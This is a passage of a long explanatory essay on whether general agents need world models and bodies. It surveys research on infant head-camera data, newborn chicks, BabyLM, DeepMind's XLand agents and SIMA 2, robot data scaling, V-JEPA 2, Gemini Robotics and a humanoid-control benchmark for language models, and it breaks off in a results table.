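The proof uses an agent's choices to recover a model of its world. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door with probability 0.3. An experimenter asks it to push the door 100 times and lets it choose whether to aim for at most r openings or more than r. The robot must commit to one goal with its first action. A good agent chooses "more than 10" when r is 10 and "at most 50" when r is 50. A perfect agent switches at r = 30, which reveals the probability. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives a complete model of how the world changes. An agent that sometimes fails may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less accurate.

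If n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error for the door is at most 0.07. For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, the maximum error is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent may not know that the event can happen at all. Longer goals and higher success rates require a more accurate model. Agents that pursue only immediate results don't need an accurate model. To open the door at once, the robot must know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely.

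No real agent is nearly optimal at every goal, but the result seems to hold under weaker conditions. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals. The error shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to agents that see only part of their world. It also proves a version that requires success at far fewer goals.

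The theorem does not show that an agent uses its model to plan, or that a probe would find anything resembling a map inside the agent. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and situation would also satisfy the theorem, because an experimenter could extract the same probabilities from it. A compact model is much more likely in practice, because the number of possible goals grows so quickly with n that no real agent could store such a table, but the proof does not include this argument.

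Both sides of the main dispute can accept the theorem, because its proof doesn't depend on whether the world model came from evolution, gradient descent or a programmer. Cannell could expect a large network to acquire such a model through training, while Byrnes could say that the missing algorithm is whatever builds the model efficiently. The theorem rules out only a general agent that has no model of how its world works.

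### How good a model has to be

A model can be wrong in many details without causing bad decisions. When Vafa's team trained Othello networks further to reproduce the board, some of the boards were wrong but still had the right legal moves. The team takes this as evidence that the networks recover only "enough of" the board for the next move. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar pattern in the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar codes, but they see an advantage in it. If the network confuses two such intersections, its next turn is still legal, and it can use its recent positions to find its place again.

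Networks trained to predict can fail to combine facts they learned separately. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) built artificial worlds in which, for example, moving right always undoes moving left. They left out of the training data some moves that could be worked out from the rest. If left leads from place 2 to place 1, then right must lead from 1 to 2. Networks that learned to predict the next state, with every earlier state visible, got under 1 percent of the missing moves right. Making the network or the world larger, or training with more computation, did not help.

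The researchers then hid the intermediate states. The network received the starting place and two moves and had to predict where they led, so it had to keep track of the place in between. Average accuracy on three kinds of rule rose to 96 percent. When agents used these networks to reach goals that required the missing moves, they took an optimal route 78 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent after ordinary training. All the networks learned by gradient descent, so the improvement came from changing the training task rather than the learning algorithm.

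The improved networks' accuracy still fell from 95 percent for moves that took one step of deduction to 49 percent for moves that took two. The researchers also trained language models with 4 to 14 billion weights on articles about family relations. Models that read phrases such as "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" worked out 81 percent of the missing grandparents, while models that read the name of the person in between worked out none. Neither phrasing taught smaller models that if Mary is Tom's parent, Tom is Mary's child.

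The world models of large language models are harder to test because nobody has a complete description of the world they read about. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to read the latitude and longitude of real places from the activity of Llama 2, a language model from Meta. Vafa's 2024 tests were less encouraging. GPT-4 solved every fully specified seating puzzle, but when two sets of clues allowed exactly the same seatings, it often accepted different continuations after each set. Those models are now old, and the proofs of 2026 required long chains of deduction, but a system with an unreliable internal model can produce such chains if a proof checker catches its mistakes.

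How accurate a model must be depends largely on how far ahead the agent has to plan before it can check the result. If each predicted step is right 99 percent of the time and errors are independent, a 50-step prediction is entirely right 61 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it is entirely right 95 percent of the time. Brooks's argument is sound on this point, since an agent that can look around after every step can manage with a much worse model. Shortcuts can be enough for such an agent as long as its surroundings stay familiar. They fail when it has to commit to a long plan, recover from a situation that was rare in training, or answer a new kind of question about the same world, as when Vafa's team tested the orbit network on forces.

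## Networks trained on what infants see and hear

The network that best learned Manhattan's streets was trained on 91 million routes. A taxi driver who makes 20 trips a day for 40 years makes fewer than 300,000. Language models also train on far more data than people get. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses estimates that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, or roughly 20 to 70 million by age ten. Meta trained its 2024 language model Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Bigger is not always better*). That is 200,000 to 750,000 times the number of words a ten-year-old has heard, or somewhat less if Llama 3's training text is also counted in words.

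Children also see and touch what people talk about, but sight can't explain much of the gap. Blind children learn language largely without trouble, as Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024) point out in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*.

The raw comparison is unfair because Llama 3 learned several languages, programming and a good deal of medicine from its text, and a child starts with innate structure. A fairer test is to train an ordinary network on recordings of roughly what a young child or animal experiences. Whatever the network fails to learn must require a better learning algorithm, innate structure, or something missing from the recordings.

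### One child's head camera

The SAYCam collection contains 472 hours of video that three families recorded with cameras on their babies' heads, for an hour or two a week, starting when the babies were six to eight months old. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) trained networks on each child's video without labels. In their best method, the network receives differently cropped and coloured versions of the same frame and learns to produce similar outputs for them. They then froze the network and trained at most one extra layer to name objects, recognise places or outline things in pictures.

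On a scale where a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs, scores 100, networks trained on a single child's video averaged between 64.5 and 69.7, and an untrained network scored 18.6. The 69.7 came from the child with the most footage, 194 hours or about 3.5 million frames. A network trained on a tenth of ImageNet, about 128,000 photographs, got the same score. Networks therefore learn much less from a frame of a child's video than from one of ImageNet's varied photographs, presumably because each frame looks so much like the one before it. The infant's viewpoint gave no clear advantage, since networks trained on 200 hours of video from adults' head cameras scored 65.6, and those trained on 200 hours of short YouTube clips scored 74.5.

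The networks relied too much on backgrounds. When a related network had to complete the lower half of a picture, it usually got the colour and rough outline right, but it couldn't draw convincing legs on a dog. More video might fix this, because the three children's recordings together cover only about 40 days of waking life.

Orhan and Lake conclude that children may not need strong innate assumptions to sort objects into kinds. But their method builds in some assumptions, because cropping and recolouring a frame teaches a network that a thing stays the same when it moves or the light changes. These assumptions are a little like the expectations Spelke attributes to infants.

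Vong and colleagues added speech, using 61 hours of one child's recordings, with 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. The recordings covered about 1 percent of what he saw and heard while awake between the ages of 6 and 25 months. One network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Training made the two lists more similar if the frame and utterance had occurred at the same time, and less similar if they hadn't. To test the model, the team gave it a word and four pictures and checked which picture's list was most similar to the word's.

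The model chose correctly 61.6 percent of the time on frames from the child's life. When the team shuffled the utterances before training, its score fell to 26.7 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. CLIP, a similar model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, scored 66.7 percent on the same frames. But on pictures of new objects against a white background, the child's model scored only 34.7 percent, while CLIP scored 99.4 percent.

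Chance inflates these scores. If a model can identify the right answer to a share k of the questions and picks at random among the four options for the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/4. By this formula, k was 49 percent in familiar surroundings and 13 percent for the new objects. The model had learned a good deal about the objects in one household but little about balls and spoons in general.

The model mistakenly linked the word "hand" to sand because the adults mostly said it while the child was playing in sand. It lacked cues such as a person pointing at the hand, which would have made the meaning clear. Still, the experiment weakens the argument that children can't begin to learn words without built-in assumptions about what words mean. Brenden Lake, its senior author, told Scientific American that today's models "don't need as much input as they're getting" to generalise. Later work with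 more footage does not support this broader claim.

### More footage and scores near chance

BabyView is a newer collection of 863 hours of video from 31 children. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) used it to train one kind of model that matches pictures with words, as Vong's does, and another that writes captions. They also trained the same designs on similar amounts of other material, then gave each model two-choice tests of nouns, adjectives and grammar. They drew the test words from each model's own training data, so no model failed merely because a word was missing from that data.

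They also measured how closely the words matched the pictures, using an existing network to score each utterance against what was on screen, both before and after shuffling. The measure is 0 if shuffling makes no difference to the spread of scores and 1 if the two sets of scores don't overlap.

| Training material | Match between words and pictures | Matching model | Captioning model |
|---|---|---|---|
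| Infants' head cameras (BabyView) | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' head cameras | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

Guessing would score 50 percent, so the models learned almost nothing about language from the infants' recordings. This result conflicts less with Vong's than it seems to, because Vong's high score came from testing the model in the home where it had learned. Corrected for guessing, the matching model's score of 53.4 percent on nouns and adjectives becomes about 7 percent, compared with 13 percent for Vong's model on new objects.

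Lin and colleagues blame the loose connection between what adults say and what the baby is looking at. When they shuffled the photograph captions, scores fell steadily and reached chance once every caption was wrong. But the matching model still scored 61.2 percent with three quarters of the captions shuffled, so a model can learn from a minority of good examples. The infant recordings seem to contain even fewer of these, and they also have shorter utterances and blurrier pictures.

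Infants learn from such days, so the networks' failure is evidence that ordinary training lacks something. Lin and colleagues suggest that the missing ingredients could include following gaze and pointing, connecting words with actions, and linking a remark to an earlier or upcoming event. The amount of data could still be part of the problem. A child of two and a half has been awake for about 11,000 hours, while BabyView averages only 28 hours per child. A network trained on it gets a little footage from each of 31 homes, whereas a child sees the same cup every morning. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) proposes that repeated views of individual objects help infants generalise from little data.

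### Chicks and their digital twins

Chicks raised with a single virtual object allow a stricter test than any recording of a baby's day. In Justin and Samantha Wood's laboratory at Indiana University, the chicks hatch in darkness and live alone in chambers with the object on a screen. They become attached to it, as they would to a hen. The researchers then show the object from a new angle alongside an unfamiliar object and record where the chick spends its time.

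*Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) contrasted this "one-shot" learning with the thousands or millions of labelled pictures that machines usually need. But a chick that sees only one object still receives many images of it. If the chick is awake for 12 hours a day and takes in ten images a second, it receives about 3 million images in a week, so it has plenty of data, although the data hardly vary.

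In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood made the comparison fair by giving transformers visual experience like the chicks'. They rebuilt the chicks' chambers in a video-game engine, recorded what an agent moving around inside would see, and trained transformers on the recordings. The transformers started with random weights and learned to treat frames close together in time as views of the same thing. After training, they recognised the object from new angles, as the chicks had. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2024), Pandey, Lee and colleagues found that networks trained this way also tended to succeed and fail on the same viewpoints as the chicks.

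*The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks recognised solid objects but failed with line drawings of them. *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains* presents evidence that transformers have the same limitation.

Networks did much worse when they had to control a simulated chick. Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, put reinforcement-learning agents into the virtual chambers and rewarded them for curiosity. The simulated chicks developed a preference for the object, much like real ones, but usually recognised it only from familiar angles. In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, real chicks recognised their object against new backgrounds, but none of the artificial ones did.

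The two sets of experiments don't show that having a body is a handicap, because they differ in both what the networks learned to do and how they were tested. The researchers used probes to find out what the passive networks had learned, while the simulated chicks had to show it by walking to the right screen. A simulated chick might have represented the object well and still failed to act on it.

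In its latest work, the laboratory looks outside the learning algorithm for the contribution of innate structure. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on simulated prenatal experience develops an organisation like that of a newborn's visual system. In animals, spontaneous retinal activity could provide such experience. In a March talk, Wood (2026) argued that perceptual and cognitive abilities can emerge when a general network is coupled with a body that evolution has adapted to its tasks.

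An ordinary network therefore needs no more data than a newborn animal to learn to recognize objects. This is good evidence against a special algorithm for vision, and it is consistent with the experiments on rewired ferrets. It is weaker evidence about general intelligence, since chicks can recognize objects too.

### A language model on a child's ration of words

In the BabyLM competition, researchers train the best language model they can on at most 100 million words, which is more than most American children hear by the age of 13. A harder version allows 10 million. Transcribed speech to children, film subtitles and children's stories make up much of the standard text, though entrants may choose their own.

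Language models turned out to need far less data to learn grammar than companies use. Wilcox and colleagues report that some of the best entries in the first competition, in 2023, came within a few percentage points of people at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. This seriously weakens the old argument that children hear too little to learn grammar without inborn knowledge of it. But the models had help that children lack, such as text already divided into words, and some were trained on the same text hundreds of times.

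The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, was trained both to predict the next word, like an ordinary language model, and to fill in words hidden in the middle of a passage. The second task probably helps partly because hiding different words on each reading makes a new exercise from the same text. Hu and colleagues found that the best entries changed the architecture, the training objective or the choice of text. They also found that scores rose strongly with the amount of computation, which suggests that computation can make up for some missing data.

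In 2025 the organisers limited this by letting models read the text only about ten times. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports no strong link between computation and scores in the text-only competitions under this limit. New training objectives and architectures again did best. The most popular idea, giving a model easy text before hard text, did less well, although it most resembles how adults talk to children. No new entry in the 100-million-word competition beat GPT-BERT, so progress at that size has been slow.

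Pictures and conversation have helped surprisingly little. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no competition entry trained with pictures beat the organisers' own models, and none that learned from a teacher model's feedback beat the best models trained on text alone. A model in a 2025 workshop paper did better with pictures by adjusting, for each word, how much the picture influenced the prediction. That fits the BabyView results, since most words in a conversation don't describe anything in view.

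Networks trained on about as many words as a child hears learned much of English grammar, but their weaknesses matter more to the question of general intelligence. They do worse than people on tests of understanding, and worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the rules of conversation, for example by being irrelevant. They also did not develop robust in-context learning from that many words, so the organisers had to keep adjusting the networks' weights for each task.

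### Whether training replaces evolution

Amodei explains the difference in sample efficiency by saying that training corresponds partly to evolution and partly to a child's learning. He told Patel that the difference probably doesn't matter, because a trained model that can take in a million tokens of input is very good at learning from them. On this view, a fair comparison would be between a child's learning and what a model learns from its input after training.

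The BabyLM results give him some support. Charpentier and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Catherine Olsson and colleagues that certain circuits needed for in-context learning appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. These circuits find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it last time. If a network has to learn even this from text, while a baby's brain has something similar from the start, part of the data gap comes from starting with random weights.

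That part seems small, though, since five billion tokens is one three-thousandth of the text Llama 3 was trained on. In-context learning keeps improving long after those circuits appear, but much of the remaining text must teach vocabulary, facts and habits of writing, which the genome is far too small to hold.

Evolution could instead have passed on a good starting point for learning. In 2025, Tom McCoy and Thomas Griffiths tested this idea by training a network on many small artificial languages until its starting weights suited it to learning new ones. The network could then learn an unfamiliar artificial language from a handful of examples, which an ordinary network could not do. The advantage almost disappeared when the network was trained on millions of words of real English. A good starting point can make a network learn much more efficiently, but only if it suits what the network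 has to learn, and nobody knows what starting point would suit human life.

The results for vision and language are also the opposite of what Amodei's comparison implies. Networks matched chicks at recognising objects but failed to connect an infant's words with what the infant saw. Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve animals' eyes and visual brains, and far less time to prepare humans for language. If random starting weights were the main handicap, networks should therefore have fallen furthest behind in vision.

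A few innate drives might explain this. An urge to look where an adult is looking would take up very little of the genome, and it would rule out most possible meanings of a new word. Byrnes's theory allows for such drives in the brain's older regions. They would improve sample efficiency by directing the child's attention, without changing the learning algorithm.

### What the child chose to look at

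A child's drives also shape the recordings. The camera points at the toy because the child turned toward it, and an adult may name the toy because the child picked it up. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that the child's actions and attention helped their model. The success of a network trained on such video therefore doesn't show that a passive learner could do as well without the child's choices.

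But the child's choices suited what the child knew at the time. A toddler who drops a spoon for the tenth time may be checking whether it always falls, while the network may see those drops too early in its training to use them or too late to learn anything new. The video also omits what the child intended and how the spoon felt, and a head camera doesn't record exactly where the eyes were pointing. Orhan and Lake suggest that a network able to choose its own views might learn more from the same number of hours. Research comparing kittens that moved themselves with kittens that were carried is a reason to take this suggestion seriously.

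The experiments with simulated chicks and teacher models have not yet shown such a benefit, but they changed the training objective as well as the learner's freedom to act. A cleaner test would let one network steer a camera through a house and train an identical network on the recording. Both would have the same objective and see the same frames, so the only difference would be whether the network's actions determined what it saw.

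## Agents trained in simulated and real bodies

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein used kittens to compare a learner that controls its own movement with one that only watches. They kept the kittens in darkness until the animals could walk steadily, at eight to twelve weeks. Then they put pairs of kittens in a drum with striped walls for three hours a day. One kitten walked around in a harness. The other rode in a basket on the far side of a pivot, and bars and chains moved the basket through the same turns. Both kittens saw much the same stripes, but only the walking kitten controlled the movement.

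After about 30 hours on average, the walking kittens put out their paws when someone lowered them toward a table, and blinked at objects approaching their faces. The carried kittens did neither. The researchers also placed each kitten on a bridge over a sheet of glass, with a solid surface just under the glass on one side and a deep drop on the other. The walking kittens stepped down on the shallow side every time, while the carried kittens chose it about half the time. The carried kittens' eyes worked, since their pupils reacted to light and they could follow a moving object, but they had not learned to guide their bodies by sight.

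After two days of moving freely in a lit room, the carried kittens passed the tests. They may also have learned in the basket that nothing they saw mattered. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues reported that kittens that couldn't walk around still learned to avoid the drop if they had something interesting to watch, such as toy cars. Walking may therefore have helped Held and Hein's kittens partly by giving them a reason to pay attention.

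Understanding an action doesn't always require having performed it. In 2016 Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested five people born without arms, who recognised and predicted other people's hand movements as well as people with arms did. The five could act on the world in other ways, so the result is evidence that this understanding doesn't require a particular kind of body, but it doesn't show that a body is unnecessary.

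### Why a body might be necessary

In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks argued for building AI in robot bodies, for reasons that had little to do with learning. Many robots of the time built a map from camera images, planned a route on the map and then moved, and some took hours to cross a room. Brooks's group at MIT instead built robots from layers of simple behaviours, each linking sensors almost directly to motors. Their robot Herbert wandered through offices collecting empty drink cans. The program that found cans steered Herbert in front of one but sent no message to the arm. The arm began to move when its own program detected that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something broke a beam of light between its fingers.

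Engineers designed all these behaviours by hand, so Herbert is evidence of how little a robot needs for a simple job but doesn't tell us what a network can learn. Brooks's argument from evolution is more relevant to general intelligence. Evolution took about three billion years to get from single cells to fish and insects, but less than 20 million to get from early great apes to humans. He concluded that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can perceive and move well.

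Machines have developed in the opposite order. Language models proved famous theorems before they could load a washing machine. Brooks was right that perception and movement are harder than they look, but his argument gave no grounds to expect that a machine could reason well without them.

In 1990, Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them stand for. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He proposed connecting a small set of basic words to the senses, perhaps with neural networks that learn to recognise categories, and defining other words in terms of those. A child who can recognise horses and stripes could then recognise her first zebra after being told only that a zebra is a striped horse.

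This solution depends more on senses than on limbs, and today's models have at least one sense. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, notes that systems like Claude grew out of language models but now also handle other kinds of input. A model that can process photographs has some of the grounding Harnad wanted, although it learned most of its concepts from text.

In January 2026, Fellous and colleagues went further and hypothesized that a body is necessary for general intelligence but may not be sufficient. They define an embodied system as one that acts on its surroundings, senses the results and keeps an identity over time. It may be biological, robotic or simulated, but its body must have physical limits. They argue that such a system can explore on its own and discover which outcomes are good or bad for it, which lets it adapt when its surroundings change. They also point out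 that every agent agreed to be intelligent has a body, and that human abilities evolved gradually from the kind of complex behaviour seen in chimpanzees.

The fact that every agreed example of general intelligence has a body is weak evidence that a body is required, because every example also has a metabolism and parents, and nobody takes those to be requirements. Fellous and colleagues allow that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, and suggest that a body may be the key to the "actual" kind. No result could count against this hypothesis unless someone can describe a task that distinguishes the two kinds. A more testable version would be that learners with bodies acquire some abilities that other learners don't, or acquire them from much less experience.

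### Billions of games in a simulated body

The most direct way to test embodied training is to train a network from scratch in a simulated body. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues did this at DeepMind in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), using a three-dimensional game world called XLand. The network received a first-person view and could make its character walk, pick up objects and use simple gadgets, such as one that freezes an object for five seconds.

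A program generated the tasks by combining a landscape, a goal for each player and a set of other players. It built landscapes from tiles and scattered cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs around them. It built goals from simple conditions, such as being near something, holding it or seeing it. Each condition φ equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. For example, a player might earn a reward of

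r = max(min(φ₁, φ₂), min(φ₃, φ₄)),

where φ₁ is "holding a purple sphere", φ₂ is "near a yellow sphere", φ₃ is "seeing the opponent" and φ₄ is "standing on the orange floor". The minimum acts as "and" and the maximum as "or", so the player scores whenever either pair of conditions holds. Hide and seek needs only one condition for each player: the seeker scores for seeing the hider, and the hider scores for not being seen. Small changes to the conditions and landscapes produce an enormous range of games.

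After training on about 700,000 games, the agent earned some reward in every test game that people could solve, including Capture the Flag, which it had never played. In unfamiliar situations, it often tried things out until it reached a rewarding state and then stopped. It is a little surprising that it knew when to stop, because its input included the goal but not the reward, so it had to recognise success for itself. Another 100 million steps of training could greatly improve its performance on a new game. This took about 30 minutes on DeepMind's computers but amounts to about 150 days of continuous play.

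DeepMind's next agent, AdA, adapted without further training. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes how the company added rules to XLand that work like simple chemistry. For instance, if a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The program could hide some or all of the rules, so the agent had to discover them by experiment. The agent got several attempts at each task, lasting 10 to 40 seconds each, and kept its memory when the world reset between attempts.

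This arrangement rewards learning, because an agent whose first attempt fails can do better on the second if it remembers the result. Over billions of tasks, ordinary reinforcement learning adjusted the network's weights until the network could explore, remember and improve with its weights fixed. A learning algorithm written by people had therefore produced a network that carried out a learning algorithm of its own.

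The researchers tested AdA on 30 human-designed tasks that it had never seen. In one of them, certain pairs of objects disappear when they touch. When AdA had only one or two attempts, it tried different combinations and sometimes got stuck, but with more attempts it went straight to the right objects and combined them efficiently. Human players also improved with practice, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as theirs, although the players complained that the game lagged. Extra attempts also raised AdA's score on more than 80 percent of 1,000 computer-generated test tasks.

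People could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA could not. Such situations were extremely rare in its training. AdA therefore seems better at quickly learning to handle new combinations of familiar elements than new ways of using them.

### What made AdA adapt

The DeepMind team changed one part of AdA's training at a time, so this is one of the few embodied experiments that can separate the effects of scale from those of design.

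As the team increased the main part of the network from 6 million to 265 million weights, scores improved roughly in line with a power law, much as prediction does in language models. The improvement was greatest on the agent's hardest tasks and when it had many attempts, so size helped it learn during a task more than it helped on the first try. However, the largest network was not always the best choice for a given amount of computation.

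A longer memory also helped. Performance kept rising as the memory's theoretical reach grew from 1,800 time steps to 4,200, even though the whole task of five attempts takes at most 1,500. This is probably because the network uses stored records of events more easily than indirect traces of them in later records.

Agents also did better when their training tasks were drawn from a pool of 25 billion rather than 200 million, and the larger network gained more from the added variety. A larger network also helped more when the tasks were more complex. Someone who tested large networks only in a simple world might therefore wrongly conclude that size doesn't help.

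But AdA also depended on some design choices. A recurrent network failed to adapt without attention, the mechanism by which a transformer uses information from earlier inputs. Adding attention recovered most of the transformer's performance. Agents that practised on random tasks did much worse than agents whose tasks a program had selected to be neither too easy nor too hard. AdA needed software for this selection, while a toddler does some of it herself when she picks up a toy she can nearly work.

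AdA also needed 100 billion training steps, which amount to more than a century of continuous play even if each step is only a single frame of the game. It learned a new XLand task as quickly as a person, but only after far more practice than a person could get in a lifetime. As with language models, whether that comparison is fair depends on how much of evolution should count as human training.

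### What SIMA 2 gained from a language model

DeepMind announced SIMA 2 in November 2025. Like the first SIMA, from 2024, it plays commercial video games by looking at the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. The first version learned to follow short instructions such as "turn left" or "climb the ladder" from recordings of people playing. It completed 31 percent of more complex tasks, compared with 71 percent for people. SIMA 2 roughly doubled the first version's success rate.

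DeepMind's main change in SIMA 2 was to build the agent around Gemini, its general-purpose language model. When a player asked SIMA 2 to go to the house the colour of a ripe tomato, it identified the red house and walked there. It could follow instructions given as emoji, explain what it was about to do, and apply a concept from one game, such as mining, to a similar task in another, such as harvesting. It also did better than its predecessor in games it had not trained on.

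After SIMA 2 had learned from human recordings, Gemini also helped it improve through its own play by proposing tasks and estimating how well each attempt had gone. This eases the problem of choosing a reward, which David Silver's company also faces, because a model trained on text about what people want can supply a rough one.

The agents trained in XLand learned everything through their simulated bodies, and they never learned concepts such as "tomato". SIMA 2 learned such concepts from text and pictures before it learned to move around. Its success suggests that concepts acquired without a body can transfer to one, at least when the body is a game character controlled with a few keys.

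### Learning from hours of robot data

Real robots can't be sped up the way simulations can, and they wear out and break things. The resulting shortage of data has been the main obstacle to repeating the success of language models in robotics.

The robotics company Generalist reported in November 2025 that it had gathered 270,000 hours of people and robots handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. It used this data to train a family of models called GEN-0. The company found that prediction error on robot tasks followed a scaling law of the form

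L(D) = (D_c/D)^α,

where D is the amount of training data and D_c and α are constants fitted to the results. Each doubling of the data multiplies the error by the same factor, 2^(−α). Size mattered too. Models with a billion weights stopped absorbing new data, a condition the company called ossification, while those with 7 billion or more continued to improve.

This is the clearest sign so far that robot learning can follow the same kind of curve as text prediction. But L measures how closely the model predicts the next recorded movement, and a small error in a movement may be harmless or may knock over a glass. The result also comes from a company with a commercial interest in scaling.

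A person awake for 16 hours a day has had about 117,000 waking hours by age 20. GEN-0 learned from more than twice that many hours, almost all of them spent handling objects, but its skill still fell far short of a young adult's. However, the hours came from many different places and people, and the network, like the kitten in the basket, did not choose any of the movements.

Learning from demonstrations works better than some roboticists expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges explains that a person remotely guides the robot through a task hundreds of times, and engineers train a model on the recordings. He had thought that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but the company Physical Intelligence managed both with only cameras by adding more demonstrations. So robots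 can sometimes do without a sense that people rely on constantly, though they may need many more examples without it.

### LeCun's case for watching first

Yann LeCun agrees with the supporters of embodiment that text is not enough, but he wants machines to learn mainly by watching. In a calculation he has often repeated, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and the two optic nerves carry some 20 million bytes a second, so the child has received

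16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10⁷ ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes.

That is about 50 times the amount of text used to train a large language model in early 2024. He adds that in their first months, when they can barely move anything, babies learn a lot about how objects behave.

Counting bytes overstates how much more information vision provides than text, because successive moments of vision are so alike. Blind children also learn without visual data. LeCun's better argument is that text leaves out what everyone already knows. Few people write down that a cup falls when someone pushes it past the edge of a table, but videos of kitchens often show similar events.

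Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025 while LeCun was still at the company, tested the idea. The network learned from more than a million hours of internet video, with parts hidden, to predict an abstract summary of the hidden parts. The team then trained a second network on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings to predict how the summary would change after each movement. To reach a goal, the robot receives a picture of the desired result and predicts the effects of many possible sequences of movements. It carries out the first step of the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the picture, then plans again.

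The team tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. The robots picked up a cup and put it in a new place in 80 percent of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65 percent. Planning one movement took about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes for a system that generated full video. But the robot was sensitive to the camera's position, and for longer tasks people had to give it pictures of intermediate steps as well as the final result.

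The robot recordings were about 0.006 percent as long as the video. If hours are a fair measure of experience, V-JEPA 2 learned nearly everything by watching and needed a body only to learn what its own movements did. That fits the kittens' recovery in two days, but not the claim that a mind must begin with action. However, the videos themselves depended on action, because they showed people doing things and someone had chosen what to film.

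### Gemini Robotics

Google DeepMind's robot models are first trained on text and images. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Developers usually build one by further training a model that already understands pictures and language. According to Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot*, DeepMind trained Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, using remote operation by people, video examples and simulation.

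Its results were uneven. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* gives success rates of 92 percent for unscrewing a light bulb, 44 percent for tying a rubbish bag and 40 percent for sealing a ziplock bag. The robots also paused to work out movements that people make without thinking. But Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that a smaller version that runs on the robot itself adapted to new two-armed robots in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. If every body required its own special solution, adaptation should have taken much longer.

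Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed on 10 November. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that success rates rose by 30 to 100 percent over earlier models and speed by 20 to 30 percent. If the gains in success rate are relative, a robot that had succeeded at a task 40 percent of the time would now succeed between 52 and 80 percent of the time.

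In a trial at two Mercedes-Benz plants, humanoid robots picked metal brackets out of loose bins and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed. One Gemini model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, and together they succeeded 96 percent of the time. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts or how long the job took. The trial is good evidence that these robots can do one useful job on a working production line, but it is little evidence about general intelligence, because a factory arranges its bins and brackets so that the same problem recurs.

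### Language models at the controls

By the autumn of 2026 it was harder to maintain that language models "lack an embodied understanding of the physical world", as *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (July 2025) had stated as fact. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm with some paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. By the fifth attempt it had produced a good likeness.

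The broadest test so far of a language model in a humanoid body came in November. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, the model practised in five episodes and could save notes and computer code, but its weights stayed fixed throughout. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, starting each time from a copy of the saved files.

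| | Score out of 100, with partial credit | Full successes in 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

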